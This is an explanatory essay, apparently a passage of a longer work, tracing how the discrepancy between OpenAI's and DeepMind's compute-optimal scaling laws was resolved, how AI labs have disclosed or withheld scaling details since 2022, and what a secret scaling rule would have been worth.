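The argument about schedules is incomplete. If a mismatched schedule raises the loss of every model equally, the U-shaped curve for a fixed budget moves up, but its lowest point stays at the same model size. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, objected that DeepMind had shown only that a mismatched schedule raises the loss, not that it changes the best allocation. They knew of no other explanation for the disagreement in the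 literature before their own work and a concurrent study.

Stopping before convergence can't fully explain OpenAI's result, because DeepMind's runs did not reach convergence either, and DeepMind agreed with OpenAI that large models should stop short of it. *Agentic Large Language Models* still gives this looser version of DeepMind's explanation, attributing OpenAI's result to early, unconverged training instead of runs trained to convergence.

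### The missing embedding parameters

Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song, in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, start from the fact that OpenAI left embedding tables out of its parameter counts while DeepMind included them. The choice matters mainly for small models, because an embedding table grows in proportion to the network's width, while the rest of the network grows as the cube of the width if depth and width increase in proportion.

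Pearce and Song fitted this relation to DeepMind's list of models:

total parameters = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3),

where N is the count without embeddings. When N is about 10 million, the embedding table holds as many parameters as the rest of the network. When N is 1 billion, it adds only about 5%.

Suppose a tiny network has nearly all its parameters in the embedding table, and a researcher doubles its width and depth. The total parameter count roughly doubles, so under DeepMind's rule the training text should double too. But the count without embeddings rises eightfold, and compute calculated from that count rises by 8 × 2, or 16 times. Size therefore appears to grow as compute to the power 0.75. A researcher who left out embeddings, as OpenAI did, would report an exponent close to OpenAI's 0.73 even if the models followed DeepMind's rule exactly.

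Pearce and Song rewrote DeepMind's loss formula in OpenAI's units and worked out the best model size for each compute budget. The exponent in the resulting equation changes with scale, so the equation is not a power law. With a corrected set of DeepMind's constants, the exponent is about 0.76 for the smallest networks, 0.85 near 10 million parameters, 0.61 at 100 million and 0.53 at 1.5 billion. They then simulated training curves for 20 model sizes across OpenAI's range and fitted a single power law to the best points. Its exponent was 0.74 with DeepMind's published constants and 0.78 with the corrected ones.

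The simulation used only published information, so it depended on a long extrapolation. DeepMind had fitted its formula to models with at least tens of millions of parameters, and Pearce and Song applied it to networks with as few as 790. To check the result, they trained five models with between 0.8 million and 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

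They also used small models to test DeepMind's explanation. The exponent was 0.46 with one run per model and one decay schedule, as at OpenAI. It was 0.49 with six runs of different lengths per model, each with a matching schedule, as at DeepMind. Matching the schedules therefore raised the exponent slightly, when it should have lowered it if DeepMind's explanation were right. Choosing the learning rate badly had a larger effect, and the exponent was 0.58 when every model size used the same rate.

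### From one result to the other, step by step

Porian and colleagues reproduced OpenAI's result with real training runs and then removed its suspected causes one at a time. They trained models of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, in more than 900 runs. The datasets were OpenWebText2, which resembles OpenAI's collection of pages linked from Reddit, and RefinedWeb, a larger collection of web pages.

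Porian and colleagues started from 0.88, the exponent OpenAI's runs gave before any adjustment. OpenAI had trained nearly all its models with the same batch size. It then got 0.73 by estimating how much compute each run would have needed with smaller batches. The table shows how the exponent changed as Porian and colleagues altered the method.

| Setup | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb | Best tokens per parameter, RefinedWeb |
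|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's method | 0.86 | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Count the last layer's compute | 0.70 | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Also shorten the warmup | 0.60 | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Also match learning rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Tune the optimiser instead, with no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

A Transformer's last layer turns its internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Looking up a token in an embedding table takes almost no computation, but calculating about 50,000 scores takes a lot. Porian and colleagues suggest that OpenAI overlooked this computation because its models probably used the same table to look up tokens and to score them. The last layer contains 94% of the parameters used in arithmetic in Porian and colleagues' smallest model and 8% in their largest.

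Training usually begins with a warmup, in which the learning rate rises from near zero. OpenAI's warmup lasted 3,000 updates, or about 1.6 billion tokens, whatever the model's size. At small compute budgets, the best amount of text was close to that figure or below it, so small models had to train for longer than they should have to get through the warmup. Once the budget was large enough that the warmup didn't matter, the best amount of text grew slowly and the best model size grew quickly, which made the exponent for model size too high. Porian and colleagues fixed this by setting the number of warmup tokens equal to the number of parameters.

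As DeepMind had said, OpenAI's short runs had almost no learning rate decay. The best run at each compute budget tested used no more than 10 billion tokens, by which point OpenAI's schedule would have lowered the learning rate by less than 1.5%. But giving each run its own full decay schedule changed the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57.

Part of the disagreement came from the optimiser settings. OpenAI used a fixed batch of 524,288 tokens, so small models got only a few hundred updates at the compute budgets where they were the best size. Porian and colleagues chose the batch size, learning rate and one of the optimiser's averaging settings separately for each model size. This brought the exponent to about 0.50 on RefinedWeb, even though the learning rate stayed constant during training. Extrapolated to Chinchilla's compute, their fit predicted a best size within 15% of Chinchilla's.

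Learning rate decay lowers the loss, and Porian and colleagues found that its benefit grew with compute. But it has little effect on how best to divide a compute budget between model size and training data.

They also nearly reproduced OpenAI's adjusted exponent of 0.73, getting 0.72 when they used the tuned optimiser settings but kept OpenAI's way of counting compute and its long warmup. This suggests that OpenAI's batch-size adjustment had largely worked, and that the compute count and the warmup account for most of the difference between 0.73 and 0.50. The same two problems affected OpenAI's later study of images, video and mathematics, which helps explain why the exponent there was also about 0.7 in every domain.

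OpenAI's errors partly cancelled out in its law relating the best achievable loss to compute. Poor training settings raised the loss of small models, while leaving the last layer out of the compute count made those models appear to use less compute than they did. Porian and colleagues' experiments produced almost the same curve with OpenAI's method as with the fully corrected one. This may partly explain why OpenAI could forecast GPT-3's loss well despite using a faulty rule to choose the model's size.

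### Where the explanations conflict

Pearce and Song, and independently Porian and colleagues, rejected learning rate decay as the main cause. Warmup did matter, so one could defend DeepMind's explanation by reading "learning rate schedule" to include it. Porian and colleagues considered that reading but noted that DeepMind's supporting experiment had varied only the decay.

Pearce and Song disagree with Porian and colleagues about how much of the discrepancy comes from leaving embeddings out of the parameter count. In Pearce and Song's simulation, this omission is enough by itself to raise the exponent from 0.50 to 0.74 or more. Porian and colleagues also had to correct the warmup and the optimiser settings to explain the gap. Much of this disagreement comes from the range of model sizes. The simulation includes networks with fewer than 1,000 parameters outside the embeddings, where the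 omission has its greatest effect, while Porian and colleagues' smallest model had about 330,000.

Porian and colleagues also started from the raw exponent of 0.88, while Pearce and Song tried to explain only the adjusted 0.73. The order of the corrections matters too. Counting the last layer lowered the exponent by about 0.15 when the warmup was still too long, but it might have had a different effect after the warmup was fixed. The steps in the table are therefore only one way to divide the discrepancy among its causes.

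Porian and colleagues' account is probably more complete, because it comes from models trained at roughly OpenAI's scale, with about a thousand times the compute of Pearce and Song's experiments. However, they tuned the optimiser on runs of 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio DeepMind recommends, which could have biased the result towards that ratio. They argue that this is unlikely, because their earlier settings had favoured longer training for small models and the tuned settings also worked on a second dataset.

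All of these problems shrink as models grow. The last layer becomes a tiny share of the compute, a fixed-length warmup becomes a small part of training, and the loss depends less on exact settings. OpenAI's largest runs were therefore its most reliable, but the small runs had enough weight in its fit to determine the slope.

### The error in DeepMind's formula

The three methods in DeepMind's paper also disagreed with each other. Two gave exponents of 0.49 and 0.50 for model size, while the third, a fitted loss formula, gave 0.46. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI investigated this in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). DeepMind had not released its data, so they reconstructed it from a graph in DeepMind's paper that showed each run as a coloured dot. The dot's position gave the model's size and compute, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01. They recovered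 245 of the more than 400 runs and excluded five whose models were trained on very little text for their size and had unusually high losses.

Fitting DeepMind's formula to the other 240 runs gave different constants:

| Constant | DeepMind's value | Refitted value |
|---|---|---|
| Floor, E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Size coefficient, A | 406 | 482 |
| Size exponent, α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| Data coefficient, B | 411 | 2,085 |
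| Data exponent, β | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Resulting exponent for best model size | 0.454 | 0.513 |

With the refitted constants, the formula agrees with DeepMind's other two methods. For Gopher's compute, it gives an optimal model size of about 72 billion parameters, close to Chinchilla's 70 billion, and a ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. DeepMind's constants give 40 billion parameters and a ratio of about 70.

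Besiroglu and colleagues found two causes, one of which DeepMind confirmed. DeepMind's fitting program averaged the errors across all runs instead of adding them up. The average was so small that the program stopped before finding the best fit. DeepMind's paper also rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which alone inflates the penalty for limited data by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

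The early stopping also explains DeepMind's suspiciously narrow range for the size exponent, 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs, and their own range was about 50 times as wide. For budgets of 10^26 operations or more, their fit is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

The correction strengthens DeepMind's main conclusion, because all three methods now support equal growth. But it lowers the formula's estimate of how much Gopher's poor allocation mattered. Chinchilla's predicted loss is about 0.06 below Gopher's with the published constants and only about 0.03 below with the refitted ones.

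### Later replications and surveys

Other laboratories have mostly found that model size and data should grow at similar rates, but the exponent varies. Besiroglu and colleagues cite Google's PaLM 2 as a replication. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek found an exponent of 0.58 on OpenWebText2 and thought that higher-quality text favours larger models. Porian and colleagues found 0.52 on the same dataset and suspected that DeepSeek had repeated some of the text.

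*(Mis)Fitting*, the 2025 survey of 51 scaling papers, suggests that errors like OpenAI's and DeepMind's would be hard to spot in other papers. Only 19 of the papers came with analysis code, and 23 did not describe how they had optimised the fit, which is where DeepMind went wrong. Fifteen did not explain how they had counted parameters or compute, and this counting was one of OpenAI's main problems. The survey is less reliable on the replications themselves, as it says that Porian and colleagues used only 16 training runs, apparently confusing the number of runs with the number of model sizes.

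Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found another discrepancy in DeepMind's paper. They used a standard formula to recalculate the parameter count of each of the 50 listed models from its number of layers, width and other dimensions. The results differed from the published count for every model, by 7.4% on average and 15.2% at most. Refitting the loss formula with the recalculated counts still gave about 20 tokens per parameter.

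Schaeffer and colleagues then deliberately distorted the model sizes. Multiplying them all by the same factor changed the best ratio but left it constant as compute grew. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of parameters made the ratio rise or fall with compute, because a fixed number is a much larger share of a small model. Leaving out embeddings causes the same kind of distortion. But they used Besiroglu and colleagues' reconstruction of DeepMind's runs, so their test could not reveal a problem with the training itself.

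*Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) compares how well OpenAI's and DeepMind's formulas predict the loss at ratios of tokens to parameters outside the data used to fit them. When fitted to runs that all had the same ratio, DeepMind's formula explained 78% of the variation in loss at other ratios on average, and OpenAI's explained 50%. Part of this gap arose because the fitting program left two of the constants in OpenAI's formula at their starting values in some fits.

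OpenAI's faulty exponent did not come from its formula for model size and data, and part of that formula proved useful. Videau and colleagues borrowed its interaction between size and data for their own formula. When they fitted the formulas to only an L-shaped subset of one collection of runs, the most distant forecasts were off by an average of 1.6% with their formula and 9.8% with DeepMind's.

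A formula that fits small models well may still predict the loss of much larger ones poorly. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) applied DeepMind's fitting procedure to four published datasets, including the reconstructed one. For each dataset, they looked for other sets of constants that fitted the data at least as well, then compared predictions at 300 times the largest compute in the data. Depending on the dataset, these fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute they predicted for reaching the same loss. They held the ratio at 20 tokens per parameter throughout, so their result casts doubt on long-range forecasts of loss rather than on the ratio.

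### Why Baidu did not anticipate the correction

Kaplan and colleagues noted that data grew faster than model size in Baidu's experiments and more slowly in their own. DeepMind later showed that OpenAI had recommended too little data, which seems to support Baidu's result but does not prove it right.

For Baidu's word models, the best model size grew as D^0.69, where D is the amount of training data. Assuming a single pass through the data, this implies growth as C^0.41, where C is training compute. That exponent is closer to DeepMind's 0.50 than OpenAI's 0.73 is, but Baidu's result describes the best model for a fixed dataset, not for a fixed amount of compute.

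A larger model can be better when the dataset is fixed but worse when the amount of compute is fixed. The refitted DeepMind formula predicts a loss of 2.53 for a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens. A model with 4 billion parameters trained on the same tokens has a lower predicted loss, 2.39, but uses four times the compute. With the same compute as the smaller model, it can train on only 5 billion tokens, and its predicted loss is 2.63.

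In DeepMind's formula, a larger model always has a lower loss on a given amount of text, so there is no best size for a fixed dataset. Baidu found a best size because its networks could overfit when they passed over the same data repeatedly, and because the largest were hard to train well. Baidu's exponent describes how those limits change with the size of the dataset. DeepMind's exponent, which describes how to balance a shortage of parameters against a shortage of text, cannot be derived from Baidu's curve.

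OpenAI's comparison with Baidu did not involve its compute rule either, which implies that data grows only as N^0.37. It probably used the exponent from its overfitting formula, in which data grows as N^0.74. Kaplan and colleagues warned that scaling data this way was not usually the most efficient use of compute, but *(Mis)Fitting* presents it as OpenAI's answer to the budget question.

The table puts the exponents from all four papers side by side.

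| Result | What is fixed | Best model size grows as | Text for ten times the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu, 2017, word models | Dataset | D^0.69 | 28 times |
| Rosenfeld's group, 2019, WikiText-103 | Compute, with equal passes through the data | C^0.57 | 5.7 times |
| OpenAI, 2020, overfitting formula | Degree of overfitting | D^1.35 | 5.5 times |
| OpenAI, 2020, compute rule | Compute | C^0.73 | 2.3 times |
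| DeepMind, 2022, first two methods | Compute | C^0.49 to C^0.50 | 10 to 11 times |
| DeepMind's formula, refitted in 2024 | Compute | C^0.51 | 9 times |

Of the two earlier papers, the one from Rosenfeld's group came closer to DeepMind's question, because its unfinished algebra concerned a fixed amount of compute. But Caballero and colleagues point out that its data term referred to the size of the dataset, while later formulas of the same form count the tokens processed in training. If a network passes over its text 50 times, the second number is 50 times the first.

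## What laboratories have withheld about scaling since 2022

Outsiders could find the mistakes in OpenAI's and DeepMind's scaling laws because both laboratories had published their formulas, fitted constants and a reasonably full account of their experiments. The largest developers have seldom published that much since.

Laboratories vary in how much they withhold. A laboratory may not disclose that it has a scaling law at all. It may announce a law without giving its form (the quantities it relates and the shape of the curve), or give the form without the constants. Or it may publish the whole formula but withhold the training data and tuned settings used to derive it, without which nobody else can expect to get the same curve.

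### GPT-4's forecast

OpenAI had reported GPT-3's size, training tokens and compute, but its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains none of these figures for GPT-4. OpenAI cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as its reasons for not describing the model's size, hardware, compute, data or training method.

OpenAI did describe how it had forecast GPT-4's loss. It trained smaller models by the same methods, with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted

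L(C) = a × C^b + c,

where b is negative and c is the irreducible loss. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used this curve to predict the model's final loss on a collection of the company's own code, which it had kept out of the training data. The prediction was very close.

OpenAI also forecast how well GPT-4 would do on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It then used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve the problems in each group. The forecasts were good for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

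OpenAI drew the loss forecast on a graph whose compute axis sets GPT-4's compute to 1. If G is GPT-4's compute and x is a model's share of it, then C = xG and the formula becomes L = (a × G^b) × x^b + c. The unknown G affects only the first coefficient, so anyone who traces the points, as Besiroglu and colleagues later did with DeepMind's graph, can estimate the exponent b and the floor c. The graph doesn't show how much compute GPT-4 used, or how OpenAI divided it between model size and data. The floor is also for loss on OpenAI's private code, which nobody else can test a model on.

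*Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) made an early attempt to go further, but its estimate was badly off. It combined the graph with OpenAI's 2020 laws to get about 17 trillion parameters and 28 trillion training tokens, which by 6 × N × D implies 2.9 × 10^27 operations, about 9,000 times GPT-3's compute. The calculation assumed that losses on code and on ordinary language are comparable, but code is usually easier to predict, so a low loss on code makes a model look larger than it is.

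In July 2023 the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis reported much smaller figures. According to the report, GPT-4 was a mixture of experts with about 1.8 trillion parameters, used about 280 billion of them for each token, and was trained on about 13 trillion tokens. Those figures imply about 2.2 × 10^25 training operations, less than a hundredth of the earlier guess. OpenAI has not confirmed the report.

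### PaLM 2 and o1

Google, by contrast, published scaling results with PaLM 2 in May 2023. Its technical report describes fixed-compute experiments like DeepMind's, with four budgets from 10^19 to 10^22 operations, and concludes that model size and data should grow roughly one to one, which confirmed the 2022 rule. The report also gives the best model sizes at these small budgets, including about 10.7 billion parameters for 10^22 operations. But Google withheld the sizes of the PaLM 2 models, saying only that the largest was significantly smaller than the largest PaLM and had used more compute.

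CNBC soon reported from leaked internal documents that the largest PaLM 2 had 340 billion parameters and had trained on 3.6 trillion tokens, which implies about 7.3 × 10^24 operations. In Google's published experiments, the best size at 10^22 operations was 10.7 billion parameters. If the best size grows as the square root of compute, it would be about 290 billion for the PaLM 2 run. The leaked size is therefore plausible, and Google seems to have followed its own rule fairly closely. Outsiders could have used the rule to estimate the model's size without the leak if Google had not also withheld the total compute.

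OpenAI disclosed less about o1 in September 2024. It had used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason at length before answering. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) has two charts of o1's accuracy on AIME, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, one against the compute used for reinforcement learning and the other against the compute used while answering. Accuracy rises smoothly in both, but the compute axes, which are logarithmic, have no numbers.

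The spacing of the tick marks shows that each chart spans about a hundredfold range, but readers could not tell where the range begins. It was also unclear at first what OpenAI had counted as training compute. Epoch AI argued in *How far can reasoning models scale* that it must mean reinforcement learning alone, since otherwise OpenAI would have had to build many versions of o1 on language models it had barely finished training.

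Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* argues that many people became excited about the charts because they misread them. When the compute axis is logarithmic, a straight line means that each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the compute by the same factor. If the first ten points take ten times the compute, the next ten take a hundred times the original amount. The line must eventually bend because accuracy cannot pass 100%, but OpenAI gave no formula that would show where.

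### Laboratories that published their laws

Joel Hestness, who had led Baidu's 2017 study, was by now at Cerebras, a company that makes very large chips for training neural networks. In April 2023 he and his colleagues released Cerebras-GPT, seven models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained every one on a public text collection, the Pile, at DeepMind's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. Their law for loss on the Pile was

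L = (C / 5.984 × 10^22)^(−0.0737) + 0.5066.

This has the same form as OpenAI's formula for GPT-4, with the numbers filled in. Anyone could download the models and the text to check it. For the largest model, which took about 2.3 × 10^22 operations, the formula gives a loss of 1.58, close to the measured 1.57. The Cerebras team also published its training settings and a second set of models, whose settings it had transferred from a small network by a fixed rule. The second set stayed closer to its fitted line. Cerebras sells computers for training, so a public recipe that ran well on them also helped advertise them, and the company's models were too small to compete with GPT-4.

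DeepSeek published more of the tuning in January 2024. Its paper on DeepSeek LLM, a pair of models with 7 billion and 67 billion parameters, includes laws for the best batch size and learning rate as well as for model size and data:

- batch size in tokens = 0.2920 × C^0.3271
- learning rate = 0.3118 × C^(−0.1250)

For the 67-billion-parameter model, which took about 8 × 10^23 operations to train, these formulas give a batch of about 19 million tokens and a learning rate of 0.00032. DeepSeek reported training with almost exactly those settings. Finding them by trial and error at that scale would have been very expensive, so such formulas are among the most useful in practice that any laboratory has published.

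DeepSeek also changed how it measured model size, counting the operations each token requires outside the vocabulary tables rather than the number of parameters. The count includes operations that depend on how much text the model processes at once. This avoids part of the counting problem that distorted OpenAI's 2020 rule.

Its experiments also showed why one company's constants may not suit another. On an early version of DeepSeek's training text, the best model size grew with compute C as C^0.45. On a cleaner version it grew as C^0.52, and on OpenWebText2 as C^0.58. With a thousand times the compute, the best model would be 22 times as large under the first exponent and 54 times as large under the last. DeepSeek did not release its own text, so nobody outside the company could repeat the first two measurements.

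Meta's report on Llama 3, from July 2024, came closest to describing a frontier model in full. The largest version had 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, using 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Meta chose that size by extrapolating from fixed-compute curves with budgets of up to 10^22 operations, which gave 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens. That is 41 tokens per parameter, about twice DeepMind's ratio. Meta observed that the curves became flatter at larger budgets, so a slightly wrong size would barely affect performance.

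Even this disclosure is hard to apply as published. Meta gave its law for training tokens as 0.29 × C^0.53, where C is the compute budget in FLOPs. At Llama 3's budget, the formula gives about 10.5 trillion tokens, while Meta's own figure was 16.55 trillion. An exponent of 0.538 would nearly reproduce Meta's figure, because over such a long extrapolation the third decimal place can shift the result by trillions of tokens.

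Meta also explained how it forecast benchmark scores. It first predicted the loss on the correct answers from training compute, then related that loss to accuracy using its small models and the older Llama 2 family. The method extrapolated over four orders of magnitude of compute and only slightly underestimated the final score. OpenAI had shown with GPT-4 that such forecasts were possible, but Meta gave enough detail for others to try making them.

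### Sparse models and reinforcement learning

By 2025 most leading developers had moved to mixtures of experts. The 2022 formula is incomplete for these models because it has no term for the share of the network that each token uses. Chinese laboratories published much of the missing work. In its July 2025 report on Kimi K2, Moonshot compared models with the same number of active experts but different total numbers. To reach a loss of 1.5, a model with 48 times as many experts as it used per token needed 1.69 times less compute than one with 8 times as many. It needed only 1.15 times less than one with 32 times as many, so the gains were shrinking.

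The same month, researchers at Ant Group reported laws fitted to more than 300 sparse models. They used these laws to design a model that activated 0.85 billion parameters per token. It matched a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters when both had trained on a trillion tokens, and it needed less than a seventh of the compute. Results like these gave developers outside the largest American companies much of the information that GPT-4's report had left out.

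Reinforcement learning took longer. The best public counterpart to o1's unlabelled charts is *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, which researchers at Meta and several universities posted in October 2025. They spent over 400,000 GPU-hours comparing training recipes and fitted the success rate, R, with an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

R₀ is the rate before this training and A is the ceiling that the recipe approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how quickly it gets there. The curve levels off, as an accuracy score must. Many of the details that practitioners argued about changed only how fast a model approached its ceiling, while a few choices raised the ceiling. The researchers then forecast the later part of a 100,000 GPU-hour run from the earlier part.

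This gives outsiders a form for the law, but not OpenAI's constants. The ceiling depends on the starting model and the problems it practises on, and OpenAI has kept both private. Developers disclose little about this stage, and Epoch AI named DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, as the main exception. Ege Erdil used DeepSeek's account to estimate that R1's reasoning training took about 6 × 10^23 operations, nearly twice the compute used to train GPT-3.

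The table sorts the main disclosures by what each developer published.

| Model | Form of the law | Constants | Data and tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Published | Withheld, though two are readable from a graph | Withheld |
| PaLM 2 | Equal growth of size and data | Best sizes at small budgets only | Mostly withheld |
| o1 | Curves without a formula | Withheld | Withheld |
| Cerebras-GPT | Published | Published | Published |
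| DeepSeek LLM | Published | Published | Settings published, text withheld |
| Llama 3 | Published | Published, but rounded | Many settings published, text only described |

Each developer in the table reported at least a trend, so the table has no column for whether a law exists. Outsiders have since worked out usable forms of the laws for dense models, sparse models and reinforcement learning, and have fitted constants to their own data. They have recovered only some of the constants that the largest companies use. Laboratories guard the details of their training text and tuning most closely. Outsiders also cannot tell how many laws laboratories have found but never mentioned.

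### The record in 2025 and 2026

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on 100 kinds of information they could publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025) reported that the average score had fallen from 58 to 40 in a year. Training data and compute were among the subjects companies disclosed least about. The table shows the share of points that selected companies earned in the three areas closest to scaling.

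| Company and model | Compute | Properties of the data | Size, design and related facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 22% | 20% | 75% |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 44% | 20% | 75% |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | 100% | 40% | 75% |
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average of all 13 companies | 26% | 15% | 38% |

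Google earned its one point on compute for disclosing that it supplied its own computing power. Of the 13 companies, only IBM and Writer disclosed how much compute their final training run had used. Wan and colleagues point out that companies were most secretive about the models that outsiders believe took the most compute.

Companies' behaviour changed less than the fall in the average score suggests. Wan and colleagues made many of the questions stricter, and only nine of the 100 questions were the same as the year before. They also scored a different set of companies, and the number that prepared their own reports fell from 14 to 7. But some companies did stop disclosing information. AI21 Labs, for example, gave its training compute as 6 × 10^23 operations in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025.

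None of the index's questions is about scaling laws, so a company could score full marks without publishing one. In its answers, IBM estimated that Granite 3.3 had cost $10 million, including $2 million for the final pre-training run and another $2 million for finding good settings. If that ratio is typical, a laboratory that publishes only its final recipe has withheld experiments that cost about as much as the final run.

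The documents that accompanied new models in 2026 were no more informative about scale. The data and training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) consists of a few general paragraphs and gives no model size, token count or compute. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credited "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" without quantifying them. *Behold Mythos!*, a review of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, lists their parameter count, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed. Google has become slightly more open. In the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), Google DeepMind named the type of processor it had used and promised more essential information than in earlier cards.

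European law now requires developers to publish a summary of their training content, but the official form requires very little precision. In Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, the company ticked the highest of three boxes for text, which is for more than 10 trillion tokens. The box below it runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion. Llama 3 would have qualified for the top box two years earlier, so readers can learn almost nothing from the answer about how Anthropic balances model size and data.

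Models with downloadable parameters reveal their size, but their developers disclose less about the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

### Competition, safety and the critics

In 2023, OpenAI cited both competition and safety as reasons for withholding details about GPT-4. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge the day after the model's release that safety was not yet as salient a reason as competition, though he expected that to change. He also said the company had been wrong to share its research so openly. OpenAI later listed competitive advantage among its reasons for hiding o1's full reasoning from users.

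The competitive argument for withholding scaling results is that a better scaling law lets a developer get more from the same compute, and rivals who read it get the same benefit without doing the research. There is also a safety argument. If a published recipe makes powerful models cheaper to build, it also helps people who will take fewer precautions.

Wan and colleagues suspect that developers also keep their data secret because copyright holders are suing several of them. Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion.

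Critics answer that outsiders need some of this information for safety too. OpenAI wrote that accurate forecasts of a model's future capabilities matter for safety, and it hoped that registering them before training would become common. Outsiders cannot judge such a forecast without knowing how the company made it. Others found DeepMind's fitting error only because they could reconstruct its data. A similar error in GPT-4's curve could have gone unnoticed outside OpenAI.

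Wan and colleagues also argue that companies have more choice than they admit, since IBM received a perfect score on compute and OpenAI a zero in the same market. The scores are good evidence that disclosure is possible, but weaker evidence that it does a company little harm. IBM had less to lose because its model cost $10 million and it was not competing for the lead.

In 2023 OpenAI proposed, as a compromise, to share further details with selected third parties, who could advise it on weighing secrecy against scientific value. European rules now similarly require developers to document model size and training compute for regulators, but not to publish them. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) objects that private disclosure cannot create the trust and accountability that public information does. Regulators can use the private figures to decide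 which models need closer inspection, but researchers cannot use them to test whether a published scaling law still holds at the largest scales.

The safety argument for secrecy also depends on what a company withholds. A rival who knows a finished model's total compute can estimate roughly how much was spent, but would find it hard to use that to build a better model. A tuned recipe for sparse networks or reinforcement learning is much easier to use for that purpose. Yet companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have published parts of their recipes, while OpenAI and Anthropic withhold even total compute.

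## What a secret compute-optimal law would have been worth

DeepMind published its 2022 rule for allocating compute but, according to the paper's model card, would not release Chinchilla itself. Suppose DeepMind had kept the rule private too, while its rivals kept following OpenAI's 2020 rule. One way to value the secret is as a compute multiplier, meaning how many times more compute the rivals would have needed to reach the same loss. DeepMind's loss formula gives an estimate, but the estimate depends heavily on the constants used.

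### Matching GPT-3 for less

GPT-3 can stand in for the rivals' models. With 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, it took 3.15 × 10^23 operations. With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted in 2024, the calculation goes as follows:

1. GPT-3's penalty for limited size is 482/N^0.3478, or 0.059. Its penalty for limited data is 2,085/D^0.3658, or 0.132. Adding the floor of 1.817 gives a predicted loss of 2.009.
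2. Any model with the same loss must have penalties that add up to the same 0.191. By DeepMind's condition for the best split, 0.3478 times the size penalty must equal 0.3658 times the data penalty in the cheapest one. That makes the penalties 0.098 and 0.093.
3. A size penalty of 0.098 corresponds to 41 billion parameters, and a data penalty of 0.093 to about 780 billion tokens.
4. Training that model takes 1.92 × 10^23 operations. GPT-3 used 1.6 times as much.

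The table repeats the calculation with DeepMind's own constants, both as the paper printed them and with more decimal places.

| Constants | GPT-3's predicted loss | Cheapest model with that loss | Training tokens | Compute | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's, as printed | 2.00 | 15 billion | 1.18 trillion | 1.06 × 10^23 | 3.0 |
| DeepMind's, unrounded | 1.98 | 20 billion | 1.06 trillion | 1.31 × 10^23 | 2.4 |
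| Refitted in 2024 | 2.01 | 41 billion | 780 billion | 1.92 × 10^23 | 1.6 |

DeepMind's researchers had the unrounded constants, so by this formula they would have valued their secret at 2.4. The refit fits the data better, so its value of 1.6 is probably closer to the truth. That value is also imprecise, because the refitted data coefficient of 2,085 has a standard error of 1,293, although errors in the constants partly cancel.

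DeepMind could instead have trained a better model with as much compute as GPT-3 used. By the refitted formula, the lowest loss possible with that compute is 1.992, only 0.016 below GPT-3's. But loss falls so slowly with compute that a rival scaling up GPT-3 by the 2020 rule would need 1.8 times as much compute to match that loss.

### The advantage at larger budgets

The next table scales GPT-3 up by the 2020 rule, which puts most of any extra compute into a larger model.

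| Rival's compute | Parameters | Training tokens | Multiplier, printed constants | Multiplier, refitted constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| 10 times GPT-3's | 940 billion | 560 billion | 6.2 | 2.7 |
| 100 times GPT-3's | 5 trillion | 1 trillion | 15 | 4.9 |

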